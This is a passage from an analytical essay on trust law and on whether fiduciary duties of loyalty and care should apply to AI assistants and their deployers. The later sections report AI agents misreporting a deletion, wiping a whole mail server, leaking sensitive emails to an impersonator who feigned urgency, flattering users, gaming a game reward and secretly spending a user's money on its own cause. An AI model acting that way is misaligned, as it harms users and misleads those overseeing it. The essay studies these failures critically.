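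The trial judge had ordered Marlette to give Margaret the house, but the appeals court reversed that order because he and Sally had paid the expenses for years and had not known of any breach. Instead, the court ordered that Cappy's estate receive whatever payments would have let him keep the house, taken from his trust before the rest passed to Sally's family. Cappy's approval of Farr's accounts did not defeat the claim, because he had not known that he could ask for capital to maintain his home.

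Farr did not have to pay anything himself because Sara's will contained an exculpatory clause that made a trustee liable only for "willful neglect or default". The trial judge thought it unjust to let Farr rely on a clause he had drafted, but the appeals court ruled that this was the wrong test. It found no evidence that he had abused Sara's confidence to get the clause into the will, and it did not think he had acted in bad faith, intentionally, or with reckless indifference. In a state that has adopted section 1008 of the Uniform Trust Code, Farr would have had the burden of proof.

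Cappy's estate could recover the money because Farr had been so reluctant to spend it that it was still in the trust. If a trustee protected by the same clause had carelessly lost the capital, there might have been no one to recover it from.

### How closely courts examine a trustee's inquiries

Farr asked Cappy almost nothing. A case is harder to decide when the trustee has asked some questions but not enough. In *Old Colony Trust Co. v. Rodd*, a 1970 Massachusetts case that Dreben relied on, the trustee sent every potential beneficiary a questionnaire but did not follow up on incomplete answers. The court held that this was inadequate and rejected the trustee's explanation that it was saving money for the beneficiaries' medical needs in old age.

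Australian courts are more reluctant to criticise the questions trustees ask. In *Williams v Robba* (2025), Justice Hindman of the Supreme Court of Queensland reviewed a decision about a family pension fund worth about A$550,000. Its last member, Anthony Williams, had died, and the trustees had absolute discretion to divide the money among his widow, Gayle, and his four children. The trustees' lawyer wrote to all five to ask what the trustees should consider, then sent more specific questions about income, debts, health and housing.

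The replies showed that two family members had serious needs. Anthony's son Peter had a severe mental illness that did not respond to treatment, and he needed a secure home near his hospital with room for carers. He had inherited a property from his father. Gayle was 63, had been treated for cancer and could not work. She owned a house outright, but her expenses exceeded her income. The trustees split the fund equally between Gayle and Peter, apart from a $750 deduction from Gayle's share.

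Two of Peter's brothers, who had earlier told the trustees that he should get at least 95% of the money, asked the court to set the decision aside. Hindman accepted that a reasonable person could have decided differently but dismissed the case. Under *Karger v Paul* (1984), a trustee with an absolute discretion must use it in good faith, for its proper purpose, and after "real and genuine consideration". The court can look at the trustee's inquiries as evidence of whether he considered the matter, but it cannot overturn the decision on the ground that he should have asked more. The brothers therefore could not win by showing that the trustees had never found out what suitable housing for Peter would cost.

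Hindman contrasted this with *Owies v JJE Nominees* (2022), in which two of three children received nothing from a family trust for nine years and the trustee never asked about their circumstances. Armstrong reports in *Clipped wings for Trustees* that the trust deed gave the trustee "absolute and uncontrolled" discretion, but the Victorian Court of Appeal still found a breach and removed the trustee.

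A weakness of the Queensland approach is that a trustee could send out questions and pay little attention to the answers. Hindman called the issue "finely balanced". The argument for restraint is that if judges can fault a trustee for every question he didn't ask, they will soon be making the decisions the settlor chose him to make.

The terms of the trust explain part of the difference between *Rodd* and *Williams*. The Massachusetts trustee had to provide comfortable support, and a court can compare the payments with that standard, but Anthony's trustees had no standard to meet. Australian courts are stricter when a pension fund member claims a disability benefit, because the member is entitled to the money if the facts support the claim, and the trustees have to establish those facts. Courts examine a trustee's inquiries more closely when the beneficiary is owed something definite.

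### When poor deliberation can undo a decision

Cappy's estate got money, but sometimes a beneficiary wants the court to cancel the trustee's decision instead. The UK Supreme Court considered this remedy in two appeals known as *Pitt v Holt* and *Futter v Futter*. Lord Walker (2013) gave the judgment in *Futter and another v The Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs*, and the other six justices agreed with him.

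Derek Pitt suffered severe head injuries in a road accident in 1990. His wife, Patricia, became his receiver, a role that let her manage his affairs. He received a £1.2 million settlement, and specialist financial advisers recommended putting it into a trust. Their report did not mention inheritance tax, and the trust immediately became liable for about £100,000 of it. Mrs Pitt could have avoided the tax by including a term that at least half of any money spent from the trust during her husband's lifetime had to be for his benefit.

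In *Futter*, the trustees paid out all the capital of one family trust and £36,000 from another. Their solicitors had said that the recipients could offset the taxable gains with their own losses, but they had overlooked a change in the law, and the family faced a large tax bill.

For about twenty years, lower courts had often cancelled trustees' decisions if the trustees had failed to consider something important. Many of the cases involved tax plans that had gone wrong. The trial judge in *Futter* remarked that, to help the beneficiaries avoid tax, the trustees were claiming to have acted in an "un-trustee-like fashion". Lord Walker narrowed the rule by separating decisions outside a trustee's powers from decisions that the trustee had the power to make but made badly.

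| What the trustee did | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|
| Went beyond his powers or broke a general rule of law | Void, so it has no legal effect |
| Stayed within his powers but deliberated so poorly that he breached his fiduciary duty | Voidable, so it stands unless a court sets it aside |
| Stayed within his powers and followed apparently competent advice that was wrong | Stands, unless there is another ground for challenging it |

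A court can refuse to set aside a voidable decision, for example because the beneficiary took part in the breach or waited too long to complain. A court also will not set aside a decision merely because the trustee could have deliberated better.

In *Abacus v Barr* (2003), a case that Walker discusses, the judge held that a trustee had breached its duty to find out what the settlor, the person who set up the trust, wanted. Mr Barr, the settlor, wanted 40% of the fund set aside for his sons and their families. He told his adviser, but a misunderstanding turned the figure into 60%, and the trustee acted on it. It had not asked Barr to put his wishes in writing or shown him the document before signing it. A trustee must still use its own judgment, and Walker thought that some offshore trustees came close to simply obeying the settlor.

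The court found no breach in either appeal. Mrs Pitt had no professional qualifications, had taken specialist advice, and had obtained a court's authority to create the trust. The Futter trustees had thought a great deal about capital gains tax, but the advice they received was wrong. Their barrister argued that trustees fail in their duty to consider relevant matters if they act on false information. Walker replied that this would require trustees to be right every time and would make beneficiaries "a special favoured class". Trustees who take advice must still make the decision themselves.

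The barrister also objected that Walker's rule would have arbitrary results. A beneficiary may be able to have a decision cancelled if the trustee forgot about tax, but may be left with the tax bill if the trustee asked a competent adviser who forgot about it. Walker accepted that small differences in the facts would sometimes lead to surprising outcomes, but thought this was unavoidable if the law was to protect beneficiaries without making every trustee's decision uncertain. The beneficiaries might have a claim against the adviser, but it will rarely cover the whole loss.

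Mental Health Law Online's *Pitt v Holt* (2013) records that the court allowed Mrs Pitt's appeal on the separate ground of mistake. A court can undo a gift or similar transfer because of a mistake even if nobody breached a duty, but the mistake must be serious enough to make it unjust to leave the transfer in place.

Exculpatory clauses matter less when a beneficiary asks the court to cancel a decision. The Futter trusts had one, but Walker said it would not have stopped the court from setting the decisions aside. A clause like Farr's protects the trustee from having to pay, but it does not make his decision valid.

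### Choosing for people who can no longer choose

Unlike Farr, who could have asked Cappy what he needed, Mrs Pitt could not ask her husband what he thought of the trust. Courts use two main standards for decisions on behalf of people who cannot decide for themselves.

Under substituted judgment, the decision-maker tries to choose what the person would have chosen. Massachusetts's highest court adopted this approach in *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (1977). Joseph Saikewicz was a 67-year-old man with a profound intellectual disability who had leukaemia. Most people with his illness would have accepted chemotherapy, but the court approved withholding it, partly because he would have suffered the side effects without understanding why. He had never been able to make such a decision, so the court had no past choices to guide it.

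In England and Wales, people who make decisions for someone who lacks capacity, including deputies, must apply the best interests standard in section 4 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005. Ordinary trustees follow the terms of their trust. A deputy must consider all the relevant circumstances, help the person take part as far as is practicable, and consult carers and others with an interest in the person's welfare. The deputy must also consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything they wrote while they had capacity, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced them. The Act does not rank these considerations.

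The two standards often lead to the same decision, because a deputy who takes past wishes seriously will usually try to follow them. But suppose a man gave a third of his income to his church for forty years and left his house unheated to afford it. He now has dementia, no longer remembers the church, and is distressed by the cold. Everyone who knew him is sure he would have wanted to keep giving. Under substituted judgment, his deputy should leave the heating off and continue the payments, assuming she has authority to make gifts. Under section 4, she would have good reason to heat the house and give the church less, because his present distress counts as well.

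Substituted judgment respects the way the man chose to live, but it relies on other people's guesses about what he would choose, and those guesses are often wrong. The best interests standard protects him as he is now but lets the deputy's own values influence the decision more. Section 4 handles this uncertainty much as trust law does. If the deputy has followed the required steps and reasonably believes her decision is in his best interests, she has complied with the section even if a judge would have decided differently.

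### When a beneficiary asks for something harmful

A trustee has to know which decisions are his to make. Farr had to pay Cappy the trust's income even if he thought Cappy would waste it, because Sara's will gave Cappy a right to it. Farr did have a choice about the capital. The will let him spend it for Cappy's "direct or indirect benefit", so if he had been worried about handing over cash, he could have used capital to pay the mortgage directly.

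A trustee with discretion can, and sometimes must, refuse a harmful request. A beneficiary's agreement to a payment does not make it a benefit. In *Re Pauling* (1964), trustees had a power to pay capital to young adults for their own benefit, but the money paid for their improvident parents' living expenses. Walker cites this as a well-known example of trustees using a power for an improper purpose.

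A choice the trustee dislikes does not necessarily harm the beneficiary. In *Klug v Klug* (1918), a trustee refused her daughter money from the trust because she disapproved of the daughter's husband. The court overrode her because she had not considered whether the payment would be good for her daughter.

A legal agent has less freedom to refuse on the principal's behalf. Under the Mental Capacity Act, an unwise decision does not by itself show that someone lacks capacity, and adults with capacity can generally spend their own money badly. If a client tells her agent to buy a foolish investment, he should warn her and may decline to act, but he has no authority to buy something more sensible instead.

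### When every doubt is settled in the trustee's favour

Farr's decisions were convenient for him, because leaving Cappy's finances alone was less work than examining them, and the capital he did not spend was due to pass to the family of Sally, who also became his client. The court nevertheless treated his conduct as a failure of care, not bad faith. A trustee who avoids asking a question because he suspects the answer would require him to pay is probably guilty of the reckless indifference that counts as dishonesty under *Armitage*.

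If a trustee stands to gain personally from a decision without permission, the conflict rule applies the first time this happens. His mistake then does not count as an honest error, and nobody needs to prove a pattern of such decisions.

Family trusts often put one relative in charge of money that he may also receive. When the settlor has allowed this conflict of interest, the pattern of payments matters more. Opportuna Legal's *When the trustee does not consider* describes *Campion v Mainray Nominees* (2026), a dispute over a trust that owned a company with a pastoral lease in Western Australia. The settlor's son David came to control the trustee. Over seven financial years, the trust earned A$1,419,189, of which A$1,161,970 went to another trust connected with David. The settlor's two other children and his grandchildren received nothing, and the trustee never asked about their needs.

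The family sued, alleging that the trustee had not genuinely considered them. According to Opportuna Legal, the judge accepted that such a claim depends on circumstantial evidence, and that a court must decide what it can infer from the circumstances. He struck out the main allegations because they framed the duty as one to consider using the power in the family's favour, whereas a trustee only has to consider the decision properly. He let the family redraft the allegations and did not decide whether there had been a breach.

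The payments to David's side of the family are suspicious, because if a trustee faced ten unrelated doubts, each equally likely to go either way, all ten would go in his favour only about once in a thousand times. But the payments are not conclusive, because real doubts are seldom unrelated. A trustee who sincerely but wrongly believes that his sister is rich will decide against her every year, and that one honest error will produce the whole pattern.

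Such a trustee can correct the error by asking his sister about her finances. If he has never had reason to doubt his belief, he may be careless but still honest. Once he realises that the belief may be wrong, that he keeps profiting from it, and that one question would settle the matter, his decision not to ask is hard to distinguish from reckless indifference.

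## Arguments over whether fiduciary standards fit AI assistants

Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about who would owe the user a fiduciary's duties, whether disloyalty still differs from honest error when no human made the choice, and whether a company with shareholders can put its users first. These disputes arise because AI assistants differ from human trustees. Lawyers can question a trustee suspected of reckless indifference in court, for example about why he never looked into his sister's finances, but an AI assistant cannot give evidence of that kind. It also has no money to pay a claim, and several companies may share control over what it does.

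### Who would owe the duty

Few writers want to make the software itself a fiduciary. Kolt points out that under the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of US agency law, a legal agent must be a "person", meaning an individual, organisation, government or other body that can hold rights and owe obligations. A language model is none of these. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) warn that treating software as an independent actor would help companies limit their liability. After Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed, the airline tried to avoid liability by arguing that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", but a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable.

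Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, considers the objection that an assistant is only a tool and, like a hammer or a stove, owes nobody loyalty. He replies that the companies that design and deploy the tool can owe that loyalty instead, but he accepts that fiduciary duty does not currently extend to conversational AI.

Marks's *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (April 2026) argued that courts could recognise fiduciary duties for AI assistants without waiting for legislation. Common-law courts have long decided case by case whether a new kind of relationship is fiduciary. For an AI assistant, Marks would have them consider how the deployer markets it, how it is designed, how it presents itself in conversation and how users rely on it in practice. A company that advertises its chatbot as a therapist would have a weaker defence than one whose users credit its chatbot with an authority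 it never claimed.

Marks puts the duty on the deployer and limits it to the job the system took on, so the deployer of a medical chatbot would not owe everything a doctor owes. Within that job, loyalty would rule out kickbacks and other self-dealing. He also thinks an assistant's own words can create the duty. If the assistant keeps telling a user that it is looking after her interests, the deployer may owe her loyalty even if the deployer never meant to promise it.

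Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He says a fiduciary must not only have power over another person's welfare but also have undertaken, openly or by implication, to act in that person's interest, and the person must reasonably rely on this. Power alone is not enough, because employers have it over their staff without being their fiduciaries. Lange thinks developers give such an undertaking through design. An assistant built for advice or companionship expresses attention and concern, which invites the user to depend on the company that maintains it.

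In Lange's account, three things strengthen the undertaking: the system's purpose, how much personal information it invites, and how long a relationship it is built for. He believes a general-purpose assistant has all three if someone uses it for months, gives it custom instructions and trusts it with personal details. His account fits single errands less well. Someone who uses a shopping assistant once, to buy a kettle, has told it little and has no history with it. Agency law doesn't require a history, since a colleague who goes out once to buy widgets owes loyalty on that errand.

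### Can anyone be loyal when control is divided?

Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (2026), think the comparison with human agents fails. Agency law assumes a principal and a legal agent. An AI agent's behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the company that runs it, the company that built the application around it, the tools it calls and the user's instructions. None of these parties fits the role of legal agent, and the user has no contract with most of them.

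Lange answers that duties should follow control. The company that sets the training objectives owes loyalty in setting them, and the company that monitors and revises the system owes care in doing so. Companies that share control also share the duties. Human agency can also involve more than two parties. Kolt notes that a legal agent may appoint a subagent and remains responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. A deployer that builds on another company's model could be responsible for the model in much the same way.

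Cheong and colleagues also doubt that AI agents can do what the duties require. A legal agent must tell the principal what she would want to know, but they describe an AI agent that told a researcher it had deleted certain names when it had removed them only from a memory file. It did not recognize that the names were still in its working context. Another agent reset an entire mail server to delete one email. Courts judge surgeons and brokers by the norms of their professions, but AI agents have no profession to supply such norms. Developers have benchmarks, but these rank models and don't define careful conduct for a court.

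These failures are good reasons not to trust AI agents with important errands, but weaker reasons to say that the companies selling them owe nothing. A trustee who doesn't understand investments still has a duty of prudence, and must take advice or decline the job. The lack of a professional baseline is a more serious problem. Marks would set the standard of competence by what the system was built to do and can actually do, which might let a deployer excuse a bad booking by showing that its system is poor at making bookings.

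The third objection concerns deterrence. A human agent behaves well partly because he could lose his money, reputation or freedom, and an AI agent has none of these. Companies do have money and reputations, but Cheong and colleagues expect it to be hard to prove which company caused the harm. The same bad output could result from poor testing, recklessness or deliberate compromise, and an outsider usually cannot tell which.

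That difficulty affects the duty of care much more than the duty of loyalty. A user who alleges carelessness has to show what went wrong and whose fault it was, whereas the conflict rule depends only on the company's role and its profit. She would still have to find out about the payment. For this problem, Cheong and colleagues usefully propose logs that record when a company's rules or incentives override the user's goals, and legal presumptions against whichever party holds the evidence.

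Both sides would spread obligations across the companies involved, but they disagree most sharply about disclaimers. Cheong and colleagues want builders to say plainly that an AI agent is not a fiduciary and owes no loyalty, as some financial firms already tell customers they are brokers and not fiduciaries. Marks thinks a company should not be able to cultivate trust and then disown responsibility in its terms of service. Lange says fiduciary law typically holds people to an undertaking even where the contract disavows it.

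### The car dealers' commissions

The UK Supreme Court's *Hopcraft and another (Res) v Close Brothers Limited (App)* (2025) is a useful test of these arguments because it concerned go-betweens paid by sellers. The case joined three appeals about financially unsophisticated people who had each bought a second-hand car, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court issues its decision in Hopcraft motor finance commission appeal*. The dealers also arranged the loans, and the lenders paid them commission for it. The Court of Appeal had held dealers liable to their customers over undisclosed commissions (Lee, 2025, *UK Supreme Court on Fiduciaries (Again)*), but the Supreme Court allowed the lenders' appeal in part.

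One Essex Court, the chambers of the barristers who represented the winning lender, reports that the court asked whether the dealers had undertaken to be loyal and decided that they were instead salesmen acting in their own interests. They did not become fiduciaries "merely because customers trust them", or by telling a customer that they would recommend the best available finance.

The ruling is a problem for Marks, who gives weight to users' reliance and to what an assistant says about itself, because many shopping assistants promise little more than the dealers did. It is also a problem for Lange, because the court applied the kind of test he relies on and found no undertaking even where a dealer had made an express promise. An assistant's friendly tone and good memory may not amount to an undertaking either.

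However, every customer knew that the dealers had cars to sell. A shop's own chatbot is in the same position. An AI agent that holds a user's card details and buys a phonograph for her is on her side of the transaction, so it resembles the colleague buying widgets more than the salesman. Assistants that search many shops and earn a fee from some fall between the two. Their deployers would probably call themselves marketplaces, and an English court might well accept that description if users could see it.

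*Hopcraft* supports Cheong and colleagues' view that users should not assume they have a fiduciary's protection, but not their reasons for it. The dealers were human businesses with motives, and with money and reputations to lose, yet they owed no fiduciary duty of loyalty. The decision depended on the role they had taken on.

Customers of a go-between with a conflict of interest may have other remedies. RPC's *The boundaries of bribery* notes that anyone who can prove a duty of undivided loyalty can still claim for bribery, and that borrowers can still challenge an unfair credit relationship under section 140A of the Consumer Credit Act 1974. Section 140A covers only credit, so it would not help someone who overpaid for a phonograph. In October 2025 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority also consulted on a compensation scheme for car loans made between 2007 and 2024.

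American courts don't have to follow *Hopcraft*, and one may yet adopt Marks's approach. His claim that the law is ready is most convincing for assistants that deployers advertise as acting for the user. For other assistants, a legislature would probably have to create the duty, as a proposal from Stanford suggests.

### Disloyalty without a motive

A court that decides a deployer is a fiduciary must then decide whether a bad choice by the assistant was disloyal or merely mistaken. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin's answer in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), as Marks describes it, is that the law should govern AI systems by objective standards that substitute for a state of mind. Courts already do this when they ask whether a driver took reasonable care, whatever he was thinking. An AI system that performs a fiduciary's function would be held to a fiduciary's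 objective standard. Marks agrees, but he criticizes Ayres and Balkin for assuming an answer to the harder question of when a system is performing such a function.

Much of the law of loyalty is already objective. Boardman had to give up his profit although nobody doubted his honesty, so a court applying the same rule to a deployer would not need to know what its software intended. Other rules depend on intention. A solicitor with permission to act for two clients is disloyal under *Mothew* only if he deliberately favours one of them, and a court has nothing comparable to examine in a language model. It would have to ask what the deployer's staff knew about the assistant's behaviour and what they did about it.

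Kolt raises the possibility of a rebuttable presumption of disloyalty, an idea adapted from Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog's work on privacy law. An AI agent would have to justify its actions as serving the user, so the company would have to explain more. But a model's explanation may not be true. Cheong and colleagues cite experiments in which irrelevant features, such as the position of the correct option in earlier examples, swayed a model's answers while its written reasoning never mentioned them. A deployer could respond to the presumption with a fluent account that had little to do with why the model acted as it did. The deployer's contracts, system prompts and training records would be better evidence.

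Cheong and colleagues argue that an AI agent can behave disloyally without any self-interested motive. In one of their examples, AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing Social Security numbers, bank accounts and medical records after someone other than the owner made the request sound urgent. Human agents who serve the other side have usually taken a bribe or hoped for future business, whereas AI agents do it because they cannot reliably verify who is giving them instructions.

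Their description of the danger is right, but calling it disloyalty stretches the meaning of the word. Under the standard in *Mothew*, a clerk who hands over files because a stranger tricked him is incompetent but still loyal. If a court treated the AI agents' mistake as disloyal, the deployer would face the stricter rules on disloyalty for an error that gained it nothing.

### What the developer chose to measure

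Lange offers a more practical way to draw the line. Developers adjust a model by choosing something to measure and then training the model to score higher on it. He sorts these measurements, or metrics, into three kinds:

- Signals that track real benefit to the user raise no conflict, because improving them is what loyalty requires.
- Satisfaction scores are an imperfect stand-in for the user's interests. Relying on them is at first a question of care. It can become a question of loyalty if the developer knows the scores mislead and leaves the flaw alone because fixing it would cost engagement.
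- Metrics of engagement that the developer ties to retention or revenue are the conflict itself, because they link decisions about the user to the developer's own gain.

The approach has a clear advantage over looking for bad instructions. If a deployer has tuned its assistant to earn commission, the system prompt may contain no sign of it, but the company's records would show the choice of target.

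It also lets a court find out what a developer knew. A developer that has seen evidence of a flaw and done nothing about it is in much the same position as the trustee who suspects that his sister is poor and decides not to ask.

Like trust law, Lange treats the conflict as a breach even if it harms no user. But elsewhere he says developers may run profitable businesses and weigh commercial factors as long as they do not subordinate users' interests. These positions are hard to reconcile for subscriptions. Renewals are a retention metric, but people often renew because the product helps them. Lawyers also hope satisfied clients will return, and nobody calls that a breach. A renewal rate is better evidence of a conflict when the developer has reason to think users are staying for something that harms them.

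The same event can fall on either side of the line, depending on what the company knew and gained:

| Event | As a failure of care | As a failure of loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant flatters the user | The developer trained it on users' ratings without checking whether people reward agreement | The developer knows that they do, and keeps the flattery because users stay longer |
| A cheaper model answers the question | The deployer's software wrongly judged the question to be easy | The user paid for the better model, and the deployer secretly kept the difference |
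| The assistant pays $450 when the item was available for $425 | It wrongly inferred that the user was in a hurry | The seller paid the deployer for the sale |

Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, shows how one kind of failure can turn into the other. Many developers train models on human ratings of their answers, and raters tend to reward answers that agree with them, so the models learn to affirm what users already think. Lange stresses that this happens wherever developers use the method, whatever their business model, so flattery alone does not prove greed. But researchers have documented the tendency since at least 2023, so developers can no longer say that it surprised them. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the assistant too sycophantic. A company that does this has a good answer to a charge of disloyalty, but a company that tests a less flattering version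 and drops it because people use it less has no good answer.

Lange adds that flattery also breaches the duty of candour, which requires a fiduciary to tell the other person what she needs to know to protect herself. The assistant has to be candid during the conversation, because people forget a warning given at sign-up or assume it doesn't apply to the compliment they've just received.

Using a cheaper model is the hardest of the three cases. Cheong and colleagues count secretly throttling lower-paying users' resources as a straightforward breach of loyalty. That seems right if a user pays for each answer from an expensive model but gets a cheap one, since the deployer is then like the legal agent who overcharged for the widgets. It seems less right if the user pays a flat monthly fee and the deployer uses a small model for simple questions. A fee for a service normally leaves the provider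 some choice about how to perform it, and the deployer is saving its own money, as a law firm does when a junior drafts a routine letter.

Nearly all carelessness saves somebody money or effort, as it did for the trustee who avoided examining a widower's finances. If every saving counted as a conflict of interest, the duty of care would cover almost nothing. A workable limit would treat the deployer as disloyal only when it takes something the user has paid for or profits because the user's choice gets worse. In other cases, lower running costs would raise questions of care and candour. On Lange's view, the deployer would still have to disclose a material change of model, since users build routines around the one they know.

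The $450 purchase is easier to judge. An undisclosed payment from the seller would breach the conflict rule. Without one, a court would ask whether the guess about delivery was reasonable. If the deployer had tuned the assistant on commission income, the guess about the user's hurry would be a product of the conflict, even if it looked sincere, and the company could not defend it as an honest error.

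Lange's scheme still does not cover the assistant that bought a phonograph from the more expensive shop because of that shop's pledge on animal cruelty. Nobody profits, so his metrics show no conflict. He also describes a duty of good faith, which people breach when they use their authority for reasons the other person did not authorise. His example is a competent trustee who lets her ideology direct the investments. But he applies this duty only to changes a developer makes after the relationship with the user has begun. He allows wide freedom in the original design, so a buyer whose assistant had always favoured such shops could complain only that nobody had told her.

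### Users and shareholders

The argument over whether a technology company can be loyal to its users predates AI assistants. About a decade ago, Balkin proposed treating companies that collect and use large amounts of personal data as "information fiduciaries". Marks, who credits the idea to both Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain, says the proposal would have bound digital platforms to duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality. Academics debated it at length, but it never took hold in law.

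Lina Khan and David Pozen were among the main critics of the information fiduciary proposal, in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Lange cites them for three objections: a platform's conflict with its users is structural, the duty would be hard to enforce at such a scale, and the reassuring word "fiduciary" might crowd out stronger measures, such as competition policy. The conflict is structural because a platform's managers answer to shareholders, who earn more when users spend more time on the site. A platform that refused to profit from attention might have no business left, whereas a trustee can refuse a doubtful deal and remain a trustee.

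One reply is that profit-making companies already owe fiduciary duties to their customers. A bank that acts as trustee has shareholders, but its directors may not enrich them with the trust's money. Erickson makes a similar point about law firms and medical practices, which could also have complained that duties to clients were impractical.

A bank that serves as trustee charges the trust for its services, so it can make money while staying loyal. An assistant funded by users' fees could do the same, but the comparison is weaker if sellers or advertisers supply most of the revenue. The duty would then conflict with the main source of income, and Khan and Pozen's objection would be much stronger.

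Marks and Lange both reply with narrower proposals. Marks argues that the earlier proposal failed because platforms have no defined purpose, users do not really delegate to them, and they do not depend on the kind of trust that fiduciary law protects. People do delegate tasks to AI assistants and trust them as advisers. Lange limits his scheme to long-term relationships with assistants and proposes it to supplement regulation and competition policy.

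The narrower scope removes the objection that a social network doesn't act for anyone in particular, but it does less to resolve conflicts between users. For example, two people might ask the same assistant to book the last room in a hotel. Agency law lets one agent serve several principals only if all of them give informed consent. Lange leaves such conflicts for later work.

A narrower scope does not remove the structural conflict either. Lange concedes that commercial assistants have a conflict of interest wherever retention or revenue metrics shape how they treat users. He says a company must eliminate the conflict if it can, neutralise it if it can't, and stop the activity if it can do neither. To neutralise it, he would separate the staff responsible for engagement from those who decide on training, and add independent reviews, audit trails and clear lines of responsibility. Desai and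 Riedl similarly expect that companies may have to build walls between services.

Lange doubts that walls will be enough. A financial adviser's commission is separate from her advice, so a client or regulator can at least compare the two. When a developer trains an assistant on engagement, the conflict helps shape the advice. If engineers cannot separate the conflict from the advice, Lange's scheme requires the company to stop. That is stricter than trust law or the SEC's rule, which both allow conflicts with informed consent, and it would threaten many commercial products. He also admits that developers might adopt his measures for show without removing the conflict, a concern close to Khan and Pozen's.

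### Duties as terms of a contract

Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, by contrast, argue in *Contract and Fiduciary Duty* (1993), as Lange reports, that fiduciary duties are default contract terms, the ones the parties would have chosen if they had bargained over them. On this view, loyalty has no special moral status, and the parties can agree to different terms.

For AI assistants, this shifts attention to what a user would accept. A user might gladly accept sponsored options in a free assistant, just as people accept advertisements in free newspapers. If a duty forbade this, she would have to pay for an assistant she didn't think was worth the money. This is the best argument against banning every conflict of interest, and Lange does not try to refute it. He says only that the duties go beyond the terms the parties have actually agreed to.

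Treating the duty as a default doesn't make it easy to remove, however. A user who accepts sponsored options has made a bargain only if she knows they are sponsored. Lange cites research on terms of service as confirmation that click-through documents shown at the start are a poor substitute for telling users directly. Under trust law, a settlor can permit a conflict of interest in advance but cannot excuse dishonesty. A similar rule for assistants would let users agree to a particular kind of payment but would give no effect to a clause that waived loyalty altogether.

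### Refusing a request to protect someone else

Riedl and Desai propose adding loyalty to the values that developers already train into their models, usually helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. An assistant that buys the $450 item has helped by meeting the user's request and has caused no obvious harm, so its only failure is one of loyalty. They would therefore train AI agents to be loyal to the user "except when the actions violate the law".

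In a 2026 article, Cheong and colleagues describe a paradox in the priority that models give to a company's instructions over a user's. This priority is part of the reason an assistant will refuse to write something defamatory however often the user asks, but it also lets the company steer the user to a more expensive seller. Developers who removed it to make assistants more loyal to users would also remove the protection it gives other people. The article warns of an "AI henchman" that ignores safety rules because its user wants it to.

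Agency law accommodates refusal fairly easily. A legal agent need follow only lawful instructions, and if he declines he must tell the principal, who is then free to act herself or find somebody else. The assistant in the phonograph story instead spends its user's money on its own cause and lets her believe that she got the best price. If it had openly refused to buy from the cheaper shop, she would have been irritated, but she would have kept her money and been able to choose where to spend it.

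The legal exception is too narrow to cover every harm to other people. Suppose a user tells an assistant to reserve tables at five restaurants and cancel four of them an hour before dinner. This is lawful in many places, so an assistant trained on Riedl and Desai's rule would comply, and the restaurants would bear the cost. Riedl and Desai discuss bots that reserve tables for resale and propose disclosure, since a restaurant that knows it is dealing with an AI agent, and whom the agent represents, can turn the booking down. This protects restaurants that ask the right questions, but it doesn't help people who never deal with the assistant.

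Erickson would let a fiduciary assistant refuse more requests, and suggests weighing how severe and likely a harm is, whether it is sudden or gradual, and whether it falls on the user or on others. An adult who asks about vaping should get an answer, perhaps with a warning. The case for refusal is stronger when the harm would fall on someone else. These considerations leave developers a good deal of discretion, which a company with a conflict of interest can abuse.

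Lange's condition for changing an assistant that people already rely on is also useful here. A developer may restrict the assistant in order to obey the law, prevent abuse or protect third parties, provided that this is its real reason. Suppose a shopping assistant refuses to open the website of its deployer's competitor, citing a risk of fraud. The refusal protects the user if the site is fraudulent, but it is self-dealing if the deployer has no evidence of fraud.

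## Models and measurements of how well another person's preferences can be known

Under the duty of care, a deployer would be responsible for its assistant's unreasonable guesses about a user's preferences, but not for every wrong guess. Whether a guess is reasonable depends partly on how well anyone could have guessed. Economists and computer scientists have modeled this problem, and medical researchers have measured how well people predict the wishes of someone close to them.

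### Incomplete contracts and incomplete objectives

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the objective a developer gives an AI system with a contract between an employer and a worker. A complete contract would state what the worker earns for every action in every situation. Nobody can write one, because people cannot foresee every situation, drafting takes time, and courts cannot check some of the facts. Even a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

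Developers have the same difficulty with a reward function, the score that a system learns to maximise in training. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and it learned to circle the targets that earned points without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such gaps between the reward and what the developer wants as routine and largely unavoidable. They consider some of them sensible, since a developer may do better to release a system and revise its objective later than to try to anticipate everything beforehand.

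Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply implied terms. Suppose a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and someone then puts a vase in its path. If the robot's reward depends only on boxes, it will knock the vase over. A worker paid by the box will walk around the vase, although her contract doesn't mention it. She knows her employer could charge her for the damage or dismiss her, and she would be ashamed of breaking the vase.

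A developer can't solve this by listing a community's norms, because they depend too much on circumstances. The worker should perhaps break the vase if the boxes contain medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, but perhaps not if those patients believe the vase is sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want systems that can work out what the surrounding norms require, as the worker does. This was a research agenda in 2018, but language models have since learned a great deal about human customs from text, so a current assistant would probably leave the vase alone. It is harder for the assistant to know whether this particular user would pay $31 for a dozen eggs.

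Their article also draws on economic work about jobs with several parts, only some of which an employer can measure. If a garage pays its mechanics for each completed repair, they have a reason to tell customers that cars in good condition need fixing. A similar problem arises with a shopping assistant, because suitability is much harder to measure than price. A developer that strongly rewards low prices may end up with an assistant that buys cheap things its users dislike. This could be purely a failure of care, since it can happen without anyone profiting.

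### Filling the gaps with legal standards

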